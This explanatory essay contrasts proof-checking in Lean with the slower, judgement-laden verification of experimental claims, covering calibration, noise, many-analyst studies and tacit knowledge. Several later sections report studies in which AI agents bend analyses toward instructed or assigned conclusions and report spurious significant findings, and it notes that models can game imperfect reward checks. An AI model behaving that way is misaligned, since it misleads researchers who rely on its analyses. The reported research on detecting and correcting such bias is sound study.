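# Whether AI Systems Can Judge Experimental Data as Scientists Do, and Why Science Is Harder to Verify than Mathematics

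## How a proof is checked and how an experimental claim is checked

Scientific judgement is the ability to decide what experimental results mean and how far to believe them. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about how much of this ability current systems have and how they could acquire the rest. Most of these systems are language models, which developers train on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and then train further to follow instructions and solve problems. An agent is a language model that works through many steps using tools such as code, databases or laboratory instruments.

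AI systems have already settled mathematical questions that people had worked on for generations, partly because a computer can check a proof. A verifier is any procedure that determines whether a proposed answer is right, such as a program, a measurement or a panel of experts. When the verifier is a fast program, developers can give a model many problems and automatically reward it for each correct answer, a training signal called a verifiable reward. Experimental science also has verifiers, but they are slower, and people have to make decisions at almost every stage.

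### Checking a proof

Mathematicians usually write proofs in a mixture of prose and symbols, and their colleagues check them by reading. A proof assistant is software for writing proofs so explicitly that a machine can check every step. Lean is the most popular proof assistant among mathematicians, according to *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026).

A proof in Lean starts with a formal statement, which is the theorem written as code with every concept in it defined. The author then usually builds the proof with tactics, small programs that fill in routine steps and produce a long, completely explicit proof term. A small program called the kernel checks each step of this term. If the term combines a proof of A with a proof that A implies B, the kernel accepts the result as a proof of B. If a step doesn't follow a rule of the logic, the kernel returns an error.

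The Lean manual describes the kernel as a minimal program that only checks proof terms. A faulty tactic therefore cannot get a false theorem accepted, because the kernel rejects any faulty term the tactic produces. The documentation of Rocq, another proof assistant, calls this design the de Bruijn criterion. Users have to trust only a small part of the system, however complicated the whole becomes. They don't have to trust a proof's author either, because the same program checks every proof, whether it comes from a stranger, a famous professor or a language model.

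Users still have to trust the statement being proved. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives a two-line example on his blog Xena, in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). The code appears to state Fermat's Last Theorem, that for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ. But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean still accepts it as a well-formed statement, and only an attempt to prove it would fail. Somebody who knows the mathematics has to read the statement and check that it means what its author intended. In practice, Buzzard found that of 290 theorems OpenAI released in October 2026 with Lean code attached, around 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never claimed that it did.

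The kernel is also software and can have bugs. Breitner (2026), a Lean developer, recounts in *Riemann con leche* that AI models became very good at finding them in 2026. The standard precaution is to run a proof through several checkers written by different people, since the same bug is unlikely to be in all of them. Lean now also comes with con-leche, a checker that has been proved correct relative to ordinary set theory. It can check Mathlib, Lean's main library of 2.5 million lines, in about 100 seconds, according to de Moura (2026) in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*. Even the strictest procedure relies on a few assumptions, which are the same for every theorem. According to *Validating a Lean Proof* in the Lean Language Reference, they include the soundness of Lean's logic and the absence of a bug common to every checker.

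### Hard to find, quick to check

Some mathematical answers are so easy to check that they hardly need a proof assistant. The Jacobian conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length by adding and multiplying. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much it stretches space around each point, and where the determinant is not zero, the map can be reversed nearby. According to the conjecture, if the determinant has the same non-zero value everywhere, then another polynomial map reverses the original everywhere.

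On 20 July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that this is false. He did so in a very casual social media post, which gave Monash Lens its title, *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*. He had found the counterexample with Fable, one of Anthropic's Claude models. It is a map of three variables:

$$F(x,y,z)=\big((1+xy)^3z+y^2(1+xy)(4+3xy),\;\; y+3x(1+xy)^2z+3xy^2(4+3xy),\;\; 2x-3x^2y-x^3z\big)$$

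A patient student can confirm that the map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere. To show that the map cannot be reversed, it is enough to find different inputs with the same output. The inputs (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all give (−1/4, 0, 0), so no rule could recover the input from the output. For the second input, xy = −3/2, so 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy both equal −1/2. The first coordinate of the output is then −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4, and the other two are 0.

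Finding the map was much harder than checking it. The mathematician Terence Tao worked through the example in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on his blog What's new. For a map of this degree, the determinant could have been a polynomial of degree 18, and 1,329 of its coefficients had to vanish. A general polynomial of degree seven in three variables has only 120 coefficients to adjust. Tao thought a brute-force search was highly unlikely to find such a map, but he called the check "an extremely quick verification". Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) independently confirmed the counterexample in a third proof assistant, Isabelle, and extended it to every higher dimension. Their entry, *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, is dated the day of the announcement. The two-dimensional case is still open.

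Most proofs are much longer. On 20 November 2026 Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude, that runs to 17 million lines of Lean. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) explains that it gives the best possible bound on how far the count of primes can stray from its expected value. Alpöge published only the code, with no conventional paper setting out the argument. Within a day the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The formal statement was already in Mathlib, and Loeffler and Stoll had reported on it in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), before anyone had a proof. Dozens of people compiled the code, and several independent checkers accepted the result.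 One checker took just under 28 minutes and another, con-leche, took a little over three minutes, according to the Chinese outlet 新智元 in *黎曼猜想迎来大结局！Lean官方认证：Claude证明无误* (2026).

The Association for Human Mathematics objected in its *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that no human could claim to understand the proof or take responsibility for it, and that no mathematician could be fully certain of it. The kernel's certification, which came out a few hours later, answers the doubt about correctness about as well as anything in mathematics can, but people still have to work out why the theorem is true.

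### From a reading to a claim

A kernel cannot check a claim about nature, because the natural sciences have no agreed set of axioms from which to derive it, as Cornelio, Ito and colleagues (2025) note in *The Need for Verification in AI-Driven Scientific Discovery*. Quantum mechanics and gravity, for instance, are not consistent with each other. Scientists have to argue from measurements instead, and even a routine measurement involves many steps.

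Bogen and Woodward (1988), in *Saving the Phenomena*, use the melting point of lead, about 327.5 °C, to distinguish data from phenomena. The philosopher Ernest Nagel had given "lead melts at 327 degrees" as an example of a law about things people can observe, and they replied that nobody observes the melting point itself. An experimenter observes thermometer readings, the data, which differ slightly even when the same thermometer is used on the same sample. The experimenter then infers the melting point, the phenomenon, from these data. It is a stable feature of the world and may not equal any of the readings. The distinction matters because theories explain phenomena but mostly cannot explain data. A theory of molecular structure might explain why lead melts near 327 degrees, but not why one reading was 327.9, since that also depended on the purity of the sample, the workings of the thermometer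 and the way somebody read it.

In an invented example, a chemist suspects that a batch of lead contains tin, which would lower its melting point, and melts a sample to find out. Following a standard method that Bogen and Woodward describe, the chemist puts finely powdered metal in a very thin glass tube and fixes a temperature sensor to the outside. The sensor produces a small voltage, which the instrument converts into degrees, and the chemist records the temperature when the tube changes colour. Even a very thin tube separates the lead from the sensor, so the two are never at quite the same temperature. Also, no one can tell precisely when melting begins.

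Here the chemist already has to decide things that no rule settles, such as whether a faint darkening is the change of colour or only a shadow, whether the sensor has worked loose, and whether the furnace is heating so fast that the sensor lags behind. Someone who has melted a lot of metal will often notice such trouble at once. This is physical common sense, a working sense of how materials, instruments and living samples behave and go wrong. Much of it is tacit, meaning that the people who have it could not write it all down.

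Next, the chemist calibrates the sensor by measuring something with a known value. Tin freezes at 231.9 °C, below lead's freezing point, and zinc at 419.5 °C, above it. If the sensor reads two degrees high at both, the chemist subtracts two degrees from the lead readings. An error that shifts all the readings in the same direction is called a systematic error. Taking more readings does not remove it and only makes the wrong answer look more precise. Calibration also relies on standards that somebody had to establish. The boiling point of water, for example, changes with air pressure, so thermometer makers could not rely on it as a fixed point until a committee that the Royal Society set up in 1776 recommended a standard pressure.

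A temperature reading is evidence only if many other things are true, which philosophers call auxiliary assumptions. One is that the sensor behaves at 327 degrees as it did at the temperatures where the chemist tested it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in *Theory and Observation in Science* (2009), gives the example of taking a patient's temperature with a thermometer. If one of the assumptions is false, the reading loses its value, whether or not the investigator thought of that assumption. A Lean proof also rests on assumptions, but a command prints the axioms it uses, and there is no equivalent way to list the assumptions behind a thermometer reading.

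The chemist also needs a control, a comparison run that is the same in every respect except the one under test. Here the control is pure lead, in the same kind of tube, with the same sensor and the same rate of heating. Suppose the chemist ran all the suspect lead on Monday and all the pure lead on Tuesday, and the furnace behaved differently on the two days. The day would then be a confounder, something that varies along with the factor under test and could by itself produce a difference in the results. Running the samples in random order guards against this problem, but not against a difference in how finely someone ground the two powders, which the chemist has to think of before correcting for it.

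### What the numbers can settle

Repeated measurements, or replicates, reduce the effect of random error, the many small disturbances that push some readings up and others down. If these disturbances are independent, similar in size, equally likely to be positive or negative, and add together, the readings follow a bell curve and their mean is a good estimate of the true value. The uncertainty of the mean is its standard error, s/√n, where s is the standard deviation (roughly, how far a typical reading lies from the mean) and n is the number of readings.

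Suppose the chemist takes nine readings of pure lead, with a mean of 327.5 degrees and a standard deviation of 0.6. The standard error is 0.6/√9, or 0.2 degrees. Nine readings of the suspect batch have the same spread and a mean of 326.6, but a tenth reading is 319.

The chemist's conclusion depends on whether the tenth reading is kept. Without it, the two means differ by 0.9 degrees, a little over three times the standard error of the difference. A statistical test shows that if the two metals melted at the same temperature, random error alone would produce a gap at least this large less than once in a hundred times. The usual threshold is one in twenty, so the chemist has found a difference. With the tenth reading included, the gap grows to about 1.7 degrees, but the scatter grows so much that chance would produce such a result around seven times in a hundred, which is too often to count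 as a difference by the same convention.

A laboratory can choose a formula for rejecting outliers in advance, but the chemist can't use it to find out whether the tube was cracked. The chemist goes back and looks, or remembers that the sensor slipped, or considers whether a lump of some other metal in the powder could have caused the odd reading, which would make it the most interesting one. Deciding what a result means in its setting, and how far to trust it, is domain judgement. That decision becomes part of the evidence, and readers of the published figure have to trust that the chemist made it honestly and well. The Stanford entry quotes Bogen's remark that impure evidence of this sort "often tells us more about the world" than the pure evidence, free of such judgements, that philosophers once hoped for.

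Even a clear result in the statistical test rules out only chance. Tin would explain the lower melting point, but so would silver or a sensor placed closer to one set of tubes than the other. The readings fit all three explanations, and philosophers call this problem underdetermination. The chemist has to decide which explanations are worth testing, perhaps with a chemical assay for tin or a second run with the sensors exchanged, and which are too implausible to test.

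Scientists sometimes badly misjudge experimental claims. In 1966 the Soviet scientist Boris Derjaguin lectured in England on a new form of water, known as "polywater", which a colleague had made by condensing vapour in fine quartz tubes. It was 15 times as viscous as ordinary water, boiled above 100 °C and froze below zero. The measurements were real, but other chemists eventually traced the strange properties to impurities in the samples. The National Research Council, in *Threshold Phenomena* (1995), cites polywater as a warning that the wish to believe in something new can overpower the demand for well-controlled evidence.

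The last step in checking an experimental claim is replication, in which another laboratory repeats the work with its own samples and instruments. This can expose systematic errors that the first group could not see in its own equipment. Replication seldom gives a clear yes or no. Surveying Subjective Phenomena shows in *Fallibility of Measurement in other Sciences* that published values vary from one study to another even for a property as elementary as the thermal conductivity of copper. When a second laboratory gets a different figure, somebody has to work out which of the two was wrong, or whether they were measuring the same thing.

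### How benchmarks grade a model

Researchers mostly compare AI systems with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed way of scoring the answers. When a task has one correct answer, such as a number or a multiple-choice option, a program compares the model's answer with the stored one. The program runs computer code and checks the output, and it checks a formal proof with the kernel. Open-ended answers need a rubric, a list of criteria that experts have written, which a person or another language model uses to award points.

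The chemist's problem would supply questions of both kinds. A program can easily grade a model's calculation of the standard error. The model's decision to throw out the tenth reading is harder to grade, because the stored answer can only be an expert's decision or the result of a later experiment. If it is an expert's decision, a high score shows that the model agrees with the expert, who may have been wrong. Comparing the model with scientists also requires scientists to take the test with the same data and tools and a similar amount of time, which many benchmarks leave out.

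## The view that natural science has no cheap and final check

Some researchers expect AI to improve more slowly at natural science than it has at mathematics, because no experiment gives an answer as quickly or as conclusively as a proof assistant does. A proof assistant can check a proof in minutes, and its acceptance settles whether the proof is correct. Testing a claim in a laboratory may take months, and other scientists can dispute the result at any time. Experiments present four separate difficulties: results are noisy, equipment may be faulty, the work takes time and materials, and the results cover only a small part of what scientists go on to claim.

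### Noise lets false claims through

A noisy test passes some false claims, and the more false claims scientists test, the more pass. Suppose a company screens 1,000 compounds, of which 10 kill a certain bacterium. Its test detects 8 of the 10. At the usual significance threshold of one in twenty, it also passes about 50 of the 990 ineffective compounds by chance, so only about one in seven of the compounds that pass kills the bacterium.

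A model can submit a million wrong proofs to a proof assistant, which will reject them all unless its kernel has a bug. Developers can therefore let the model guess as often as they like and keep whatever passes. In *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, Zitnik and colleagues (2026) point out that methods that generate and score large numbers of candidates have improved bounds on mathematical problems that had been open for decades. In a laboratory, the same approach produces false positives along with discoveries. Cornelio and colleagues write that language models now propose hypotheses much faster than experts can check them.

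The company can retest the 58 or so compounds that passed. If the errors in the second test are independent of those in the first, about six good compounds and two or three useless ones will pass again. But the company pays for every repeat, and halving the standard error takes four times as many readings. Retesting doesn't help if a contaminated reagent caused the false positives and the company uses the same bottle again.

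### A failed prediction and a faulty instrument

Scientists never test a hypothesis by itself. They derive a prediction from the hypothesis together with auxiliary assumptions, such as that the instrument works and the sample is pure. If the prediction fails, this shows only that the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is false. The French physicist Pierre Duhem made this argument about physics in 1906. In 1951 the American philosopher W. V. Quine extended it to knowledge in general, arguing that people can keep any belief if they change enough of their others. Philosophers call this the Duhem–Quine thesis. It is one source of underdetermination, since a false hypothesis and a false assumption can each explain the same failed prediction.

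The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel compares two cases from astronomy in an essay on his interview with the physicist Michael Nielsen. In the 1840s Uranus did not follow the path astronomers had calculated from Newton's theory of gravity. Urbain Le Verrier kept the theory and gave up the assumption that astronomers knew all the planets. He worked out where an unknown planet would have to be, and in 1846 observers found Neptune almost exactly there.

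Mercury's orbit also turned more than Newton's theory predicted, by 43 arcseconds (about a hundredth of a degree) a century. Astronomers again proposed an unseen planet, which they called Vulcan, but in 1915 Einstein explained the discrepancy with a new theory of gravity, general relativity. The astronomers had reasoned in the same way both times, and they could not have told from the anomalies alone that Newton's theory would hold in the first case but fail in the second.

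How much a failed prediction counts against a hypothesis depends on how far the scientist trusts the equipment. Suppose a biologist gives the hypothesis H, that a tissue sample contains a certain protein, a prior probability (its probability before the test) of 0.5. The biologist then runs an assay, a laboratory test that should give a signal if the protein is present. If the protein is present, a signal appears with probability 0.95 when the assay works and 0.2 when it is faulty. If the protein is absent, a false signal appears with probability 0.1, whether or not the assay works.

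No signal appears. If w is the probability that the assay works, the chance of this result when the protein is present is

$$P(\text{no signal}\mid H)=0.05\,w+0.8\,(1-w)$$

When the protein is absent, the chance is 0.9. Bayes' rule is the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. Since the protein was as likely to be present as absent, it gives

$$P(H\mid\text{no signal})=\frac{P(\text{no signal}\mid H)}{P(\text{no signal}\mid H)+0.9}$$

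| Chance that the assay works | Chance of no signal if the protein is present | Probability that the protein is present, given no signal |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 80% | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| 40% | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.47 |

After a negative result, a biologist who thinks the assay works 80% of the time will probably drop the hypothesis, while a colleague who puts the figure at 40% will want to run the test again. Both have the same data and have done the arithmetic correctly, but they disagree about how reliable the assay is. For the colleague, the result also raises the probability that the assay is faulty from 60% to about 73%.

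The colleague can check the assay with a positive control, a sample known to contain the protein. If the control gives a signal, the probability that the assay works rises from 40% to 76%. The missing signal then lowers the probability of the hypothesis to about 20% instead of 36%, provided the assay was in the same state for both samples. The two biologists now nearly agree. But the control depends on assumptions of its own, for instance that nobody mislabelled the tube.

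Sometimes no such control exists, because nobody knows what the right result would look like. Scientists can then judge the apparatus only by whether it gives correct results, and the results only by whether the apparatus works. The sociologist Harry Collins called this the experimenter's regress and thought scientists escape it by negotiating with one another, influenced partly by their careers and social interests. Spescha is less pessimistic in *Why Some Sciences Achieve More Rapid Progress* (2026), which lists several ways scientists find faults. They calibrate instruments, deliberately interfere with the experiment to see whether the result responds as it should, and rebuild the apparatus to avoid a suspected source of error.

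### The cost of testing, and the cases nobody tests

Scientists usually wait much longer for a result than the few minutes it took to check the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. A programmer gets feedback on an algorithm almost at once, according to Spescha, and a chemist often has a result within hours or days, but a randomised trial in medicine can take years. Some particle physics experiments take decades from first plans to reliable results. Experiments also use up samples and machine time, and trials can put patients at risk. Scientists can therefore test only a few of their ideas, and they need judgement to choose which ones.

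An idea can take much longer to test than to propose. The AI researcher Jason Wei (2025), in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, gives the example of a diet of only bison and broccoli. Anyone can suggest it in a sentence, but finding out whether it benefits the general population would take years.

A drug trial covers only the people who took part, but the claim it tests is about everyone who might take the drug. Scientists therefore have to generalise from a sample, whereas a mathematical proof can cover infinitely many cases, as the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem does. Suppose a drug harms none of the 300 patients in a trial. If the drug harmed one patient in a hundred on average, a trial of this size would still show no harm about one time in twenty. This calculation also assumes that future patients will resemble those in the trial, which may not be true if doctors later give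 the drug to children or to people with kidney disease.

### Many analysts, one dataset

Scientists can analyse the data from an experiment in many reasonable ways. Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues (2020), in *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams*, measured how much these choices matter. They gave 70 research teams the same brain scans of 108 people who had made decisions involving risk. The scans came from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. All but one team had already published fMRI research. The teams had up to 100 days to test nine hypotheses about activity in particular brain regions and answer yes or no to each.

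No two teams analysed the data in the same way. They largely agreed on four of the nine hypotheses, with 84% finding support for one and only about 6% for each of the other three. For the remaining five, between 21% and 37% of teams reported a significant result. On average across the nine hypotheses, 20% of teams disagreed with the majority, where 0% would mean complete agreement and 50% an even split. Researchers in the field who bet on the results in a prediction market overestimated how many teams would find support, even when they had analysed the data themselves.

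Mistakes caused a few of the disagreements. Four teams, for example, used statistical models that failed to separate the brain's response to a possible gain from its general response to the task. But many teams produced similar maps of brain activity and still gave different answers, partly because they set different thresholds. When the researchers combined the teams' maps, they found a significant consensus about which regions were active. The teams' results therefore agreed more than their yes-or-no answers suggested, but it took analyses by dozens of teams to show this.

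Researchers have found similar variation elsewhere. *Same Data, Different Results*, from the Max Planck Institute for the Study of Crime, Security and Law, describes a project in which independent analysts reanalyzed data from published studies. Most of them confirmed the main claims, but all of them matched the original result in only about a third of cases. Experienced analysts disagreed too, and observational studies held up less well than experiments.

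Nobody appears to have given the 70-team brain-imaging task to AI analysts. The closest comparisons use social science data from a study in which 73 human teams tested whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) ran the AI agents Claude Code and Codex 20 times each on this question. The agents' estimates were mostly close to those of the human teams, and the most common result in every group was an effect indistinguishable from zero. The researchers then told the agents to look for findings that supported the hypothesis. Claude Code's estimates hardly changed, but the share of its runs that declared the hypothesis supported rose from 10% to 90%.

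*The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026) used data from the same immigration study but gave the agents opinions instead of instructions. Each agent read a short paragraph describing its supposed belief about immigration and a request to analyse the data rigorously, then fitted 100 statistical models and chose one to report. Agents with opposite beliefs tended to report opposite effects, and the gap between them was 72% as large as the gap between human researchers with opposing views. Two agents saw almost the same negative estimate early on. One took it as evidence that immigration reduces support for welfare, while the other attributed it to differences between countries and adjusted for them. Similarly, when the question was whether the balance of two groups of gut bacteria affects body weight, agents told to believe in the effect reported larger effects than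 agents told to doubt it.

Miao and colleagues asked people with doctoral-level training in statistics or related fields to review 40 of these analyses, and in 78% of cases most reviewers found no major error. A reader who saw only the final report would have had little reason to suspect that the analyst's opinion had influenced it. Alizadeh and colleagues, however, found that telling agents to be sceptical of immigration changed their methods but not their overall estimates. The two studies used different AI models, and the agents in Miao's study may have had more opportunity to favour a conclusion because they had to fit 100 statistical models and pick one.

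In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) ran almost 5,000 AI analyses of three other datasets. One dataset came from a study of whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin, in which 20 of 29 human teams had found significant evidence of bias. About a third of the AI analyses failed an automated audit, and those that passed still reached different conclusions about whether the data supported the hypothesis. Depending on the dataset, the share of agents finding support was 34 to 66 percentage points higher among those told to hunt for confirmation than among those told that the hypothesis was implausible.

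Two studies have tested AI agents on brain imaging, though neither repeats the 70-team study. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science*, compared brain connections in 182 people with schizophrenia and 181 without. One hypothesis was that the two groups differ more in connections between brain networks than in connections within them. The data supported it in every analysis that used either of two common measures of connection, but in none that used either of two others. An AI agent had earlier reported support in almost every analysis because it counted significant results in the wrong direction as favourable. The automated review missed this mistake, which a person found by reading the code and the results.

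In *NIBench*, Zhong, Xia and colleagues (2026) gave two leading models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, raw data tables from a large study of Alzheimer's disease. The models had to decide whether the data supported, contradicted or left open each of 36 claims from published papers. Their code reproduced every number they reported, but their conclusions matched the experts' reference answers in only 73% of cases. Neither model called a claim supported when the experts had found it contradicted, or the reverse. All the disagreements were about whether the evidence was strong enough for a definite answer. The researchers did not give scientists the same test. Given the results of the 70-team study, scientists would probably not all have agreed with the reference answers either.

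### What this means for training

Developers use verifiable rewards in reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to make its high-scoring attempts more likely. Wei argues that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it, which he calls the verifier's law. He also predicts that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. His evidence is that AI has solved most of the popular benchmarks, nearly all of which are easy to check.

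Wei lists five properties that make a task easy to train on: people agree on what a good answer is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result closely matches the quality of the answer, and the check can rank answers instead of only passing or failing them. Formal proofs have the first four. A clinical trial takes years, can test only a few treatments at a time, and produces results noisy enough for experts to disagree about them.

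Zitnik and colleagues describe the feedback from biomedical experiments as sparse, delayed and noisy. Sparse feedback gives a model few chances to learn. Delayed feedback arrives after a long series of decisions, so it is hard to tell which of them led to the result. Noisy feedback sometimes rewards wrong answers and penalizes correct ones. In the protein example, if the assay worked only 40% of the time, a model that correctly predicted the protein would often lose its reward.

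A model can also learn to satisfy an imperfect check without doing what its developers wanted. For example, a model rewarded for statistically significant results could easily earn that reward without finding a real effect. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) asked agents for "one compelling, defensible finding" from simulated data in which every true effect was zero. A single test chosen in advance would give a significant result about 5% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5 reported one 54% of the time and GPT-6.1-Sol 88%, because they could look at the data before choosing what to test. *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* argues that a significant result on one dataset is not verification.

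The same researchers also found a way to repair the check. They reran each agent on parts of the data and measured how much more often it chose the same analysis when the result looked favourable. Correcting for this brought the rate of false findings back to nearly 5%. The method requires repeating the analysis with no memory of the earlier attempt, which an AI agent can do but a human analyst can't. The correction addresses only the agent's choice of analysis, so it would not reveal a broken scanner.

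In *The Epistemological Asymmetry of Artificial Intelligence across Science and Mathematics*, Singh argues that science should be easier for AI than mathematics. An experiment can show that one answer is closer to the truth than another, so a model can improve gradually, while a proof is either right or wrong. Singh used this to explain why AI lagged in mathematics, but AI no longer lags there. The point about graded feedback still partly holds where measurement is quick. For example, a chemist trying to raise a reaction's yield can give a model a useful score after every attempt.

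In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. The verifier's law predicts such a gap, but the gap is weaker evidence for the law than it seems, because progress on open-ended tasks is also harder to measure.

### Theories that looked wrong for decades

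Patel argues that even a perfect experiment may not show which theory deserves support, because good theories can look worse than their rivals for a long time. In 1543 Copernicus proposed that the planets move around the Sun. According to Patel, his model predicted their positions less accurately than Ptolemy's ancient model, which put the Earth at the centre. It wasn't simpler either. Copernicus disliked that Ptolemy had let planets move unevenly around their circles, and to avoid this he had to add more epicycles, small circles that ride on larger ones. An AI trained in 1543 to fit the available data would have rated Ptolemy's model higher.

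Copernicus's theory explained why planets sometimes seem to move backwards, and it predicted the phases of Venus, which Galileo observed in 1610. But Tycho Brahe's model, in which the Sun goes around the Earth and the other planets go around the Sun, did both as well. The first direct evidence that the Earth moves came only in 1729, when James Bradley announced the aberration of starlight, a small yearly shift in the stars' apparent positions caused by the Earth's speed. In 1838, Friedrich Bessel measured stellar parallax, the even smaller shift that comes from viewing a star from different points on the Earth's orbit. Most astronomers had made up their minds before either discovery. Patel concludes that they relied on judgement and rules of thumb that nobody understands well enough to turn into a reward.

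His other main example is from chemistry. In 1815 William Prout proposed that the atomic weights of all the elements are whole numbers, as most of them seemed to be. Chlorine, at about 35.5, was an exception. Prout's followers blamed impure samples, but no chemical reaction removed the supposed impurity, and better measurements still didn't give a whole number. Almost a century later scientists discovered that chlorine is a mixture of isotopes, atoms of the same element with different masses. Prout's followers had been right to suspect a mixture, but chemical methods could not have separated it.

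Patel concludes that developers can't easily use reinforcement learning to train models to make major conceptual breakthroughs, because the reward may come decades later. Patel also thinks a community of AI scientists would need some stubborn members with unusual preferences, who keep working on unpopular ideas in case one turns out to be right.

The history supports the first conclusion better than the second. Prout's followers look wise for persisting because later discoveries partly vindicated them, but other people persisted in searching for the planet Vulcan, which does not exist. The argument also applies mainly to large theories. A chemist who wants to know whether a batch of lead contains tin can find out within days, and most scientific questions are closer to this one than to the choice between Copernicus and Brahe.

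### How far the contrast holds

Mathematics also depends on judgement, because someone has to decide whether the formal statement is the intended one. In about 13% of the OpenAI theorems that Buzzard reviewed, the formal statement was not the paper's main theorem, and a reader who knew only that the code compiled could easily have thought the main theorem had been verified.

The same problem arises when AI does the translating. To train AlphaProof, which reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, Google DeepMind automatically translated about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean. Cornelio and colleagues warn that such translation can introduce errors unless a person checks it. These errors may not matter much for training, since a correct proof of a mistranslated problem is still correct and should be rewarded, but they matter a great deal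 to someone who wants the answer to the original problem.

Still, mathematicians need this judgement at only one point, and they can usually apply it to something short. For instance, people could examine the formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis without reading any of the proof. An experimenter has to judge the sample, the instrument and the analysis, and a mistake in any of them can spoil the result.

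Spescha argues that scientists who work with physical apparatus can test their auxiliary assumptions better than those who work only with data. A physicist who suspects a detector can calibrate it, move it or replace it. An economist who uses an unsuitable statistical model may never find out, because the software produces an estimate either way. Spescha bases this argument on examples from the history and philosophy of science, not on direct measurement, but it fits the Max Planck Institute's finding that experiments held up better than observational studies.

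Engineers are in an even better position, because they can often see whether a thing works. Although a failed flight doesn't show an aircraft's builders which of their assumptions was wrong, a successful one gives them evidence for all the important ones at once, without their having to list them. A working machine is about as close as the physical world comes to a proof that a kernel has accepted, though Spescha admits that false assumptions may occasionally cancel each other out.

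The many-analysts studies therefore probably make the problem look worse than it is for laboratory science, because their analysts had a fixed dataset and could not collect more. A chemist who doubts a reading of 319 degrees can melt another sample that afternoon, but the 70 teams could not rescan a volunteer to settle a disagreement about a threshold.

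## The view that scientific judgement is learned at the bench

A chemist who melts another sample to check an odd reading has to prepare it properly and notice if something goes wrong. On one long-standing view, people learn to do this by handling materials and instruments, usually beside someone who already knows how, and reading can't replace practice. Philosophers and sociologists call this unwritten know-how tacit knowledge. If this view is right, a language model that has learned mostly from text may lack something that scientists have, even if it outscores them on a written exam.

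### Knowing without being able to tell

The idea comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher. In *Tacit Knowing*, Polanyi (1962) wrote that "there are things that we know but cannot tell." Cyclists keep their balance without being able to say how, and may even believe a wrong explanation. Polanyi thought recognising things works the same way. He considered medical students' book knowledge of symptoms useless until they had learned to apply it at the bedside. An expert on insects may need many years of practice to classify new specimens.

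Polanyi's explanation is that a skilled person relies on many small clues while attending to something else. A batsman who looks at the bat instead of the ball will miss. Experts can focus on a single clue and perhaps describe it, but they then lose sight of the pattern it belongs to. Polanyi accepted that analysing clues this way can help in training, but he thought the analysis was always incomplete because the learner still has to discover how to combine them.

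Polanyi's argument gives some reason to doubt that a model could learn diagnosis from a textbook, but much less reason to doubt that it could learn from a large number of cases. He cites experiments in which psychologists showed people nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after some of them. The subjects came to expect a shock after those syllables, but named the wrong ones when asked which they were. They had learned from examples and feedback without being able to state a rule, and a neural network learns in a broadly similar way.

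### A laser that nobody could build from the papers

The best-known evidence that scientists depend on tacit knowledge comes from Harry Collins, who also described the experimenter's regress. *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) traces the spread of the TEA laser, a new kind of gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory announced it in 1970, after keeping it secret for two years. In the summer of 1971, Collins found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to. He later also interviewed scientists at the North American laboratories that had helped them.

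Nobody he spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, although several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had all been in contact with one that already had a working laser, through visits, telephone calls or staff transfers. Even a visit often wasn't enough, and visitors had to return or phone again when their own laser failed. One British group built what seemed to be an exact copy of a working laser, could not get it to work, and gave up.

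Collins told Physics Today that one cause was the length of the lead between a large capacitor and the laser's top electrode. The lead had to be short because a long one has too much inductance (a tendency to resist changes in current). Visitors to a working laser could see the metal frame that held the capacitor close to the electrode. A circuit diagram shows which parts are connected but not how far apart they are, so people who had only the diagram put the heavy capacitor on the bench and made the lead too long.

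The laboratories with working lasers did not fully understand them either. One supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely, which another laboratory found impossible. But a second British laboratory had filed its electrodes roughly to shape, an American one had used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked well.

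Scientists kept some of the missing knowledge secret. One at the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article always includes enough to show that the work was done, but never enough for anyone else to repeat it. Others said that they answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing. A dozen laboratories is also a small sample, and Collins allowed that somebody might one day build the laser from published sources. He mentions an American group that was trying to follow a later article with scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers, but the group had begun by telephoning the authors to ask whether the measurements were right.

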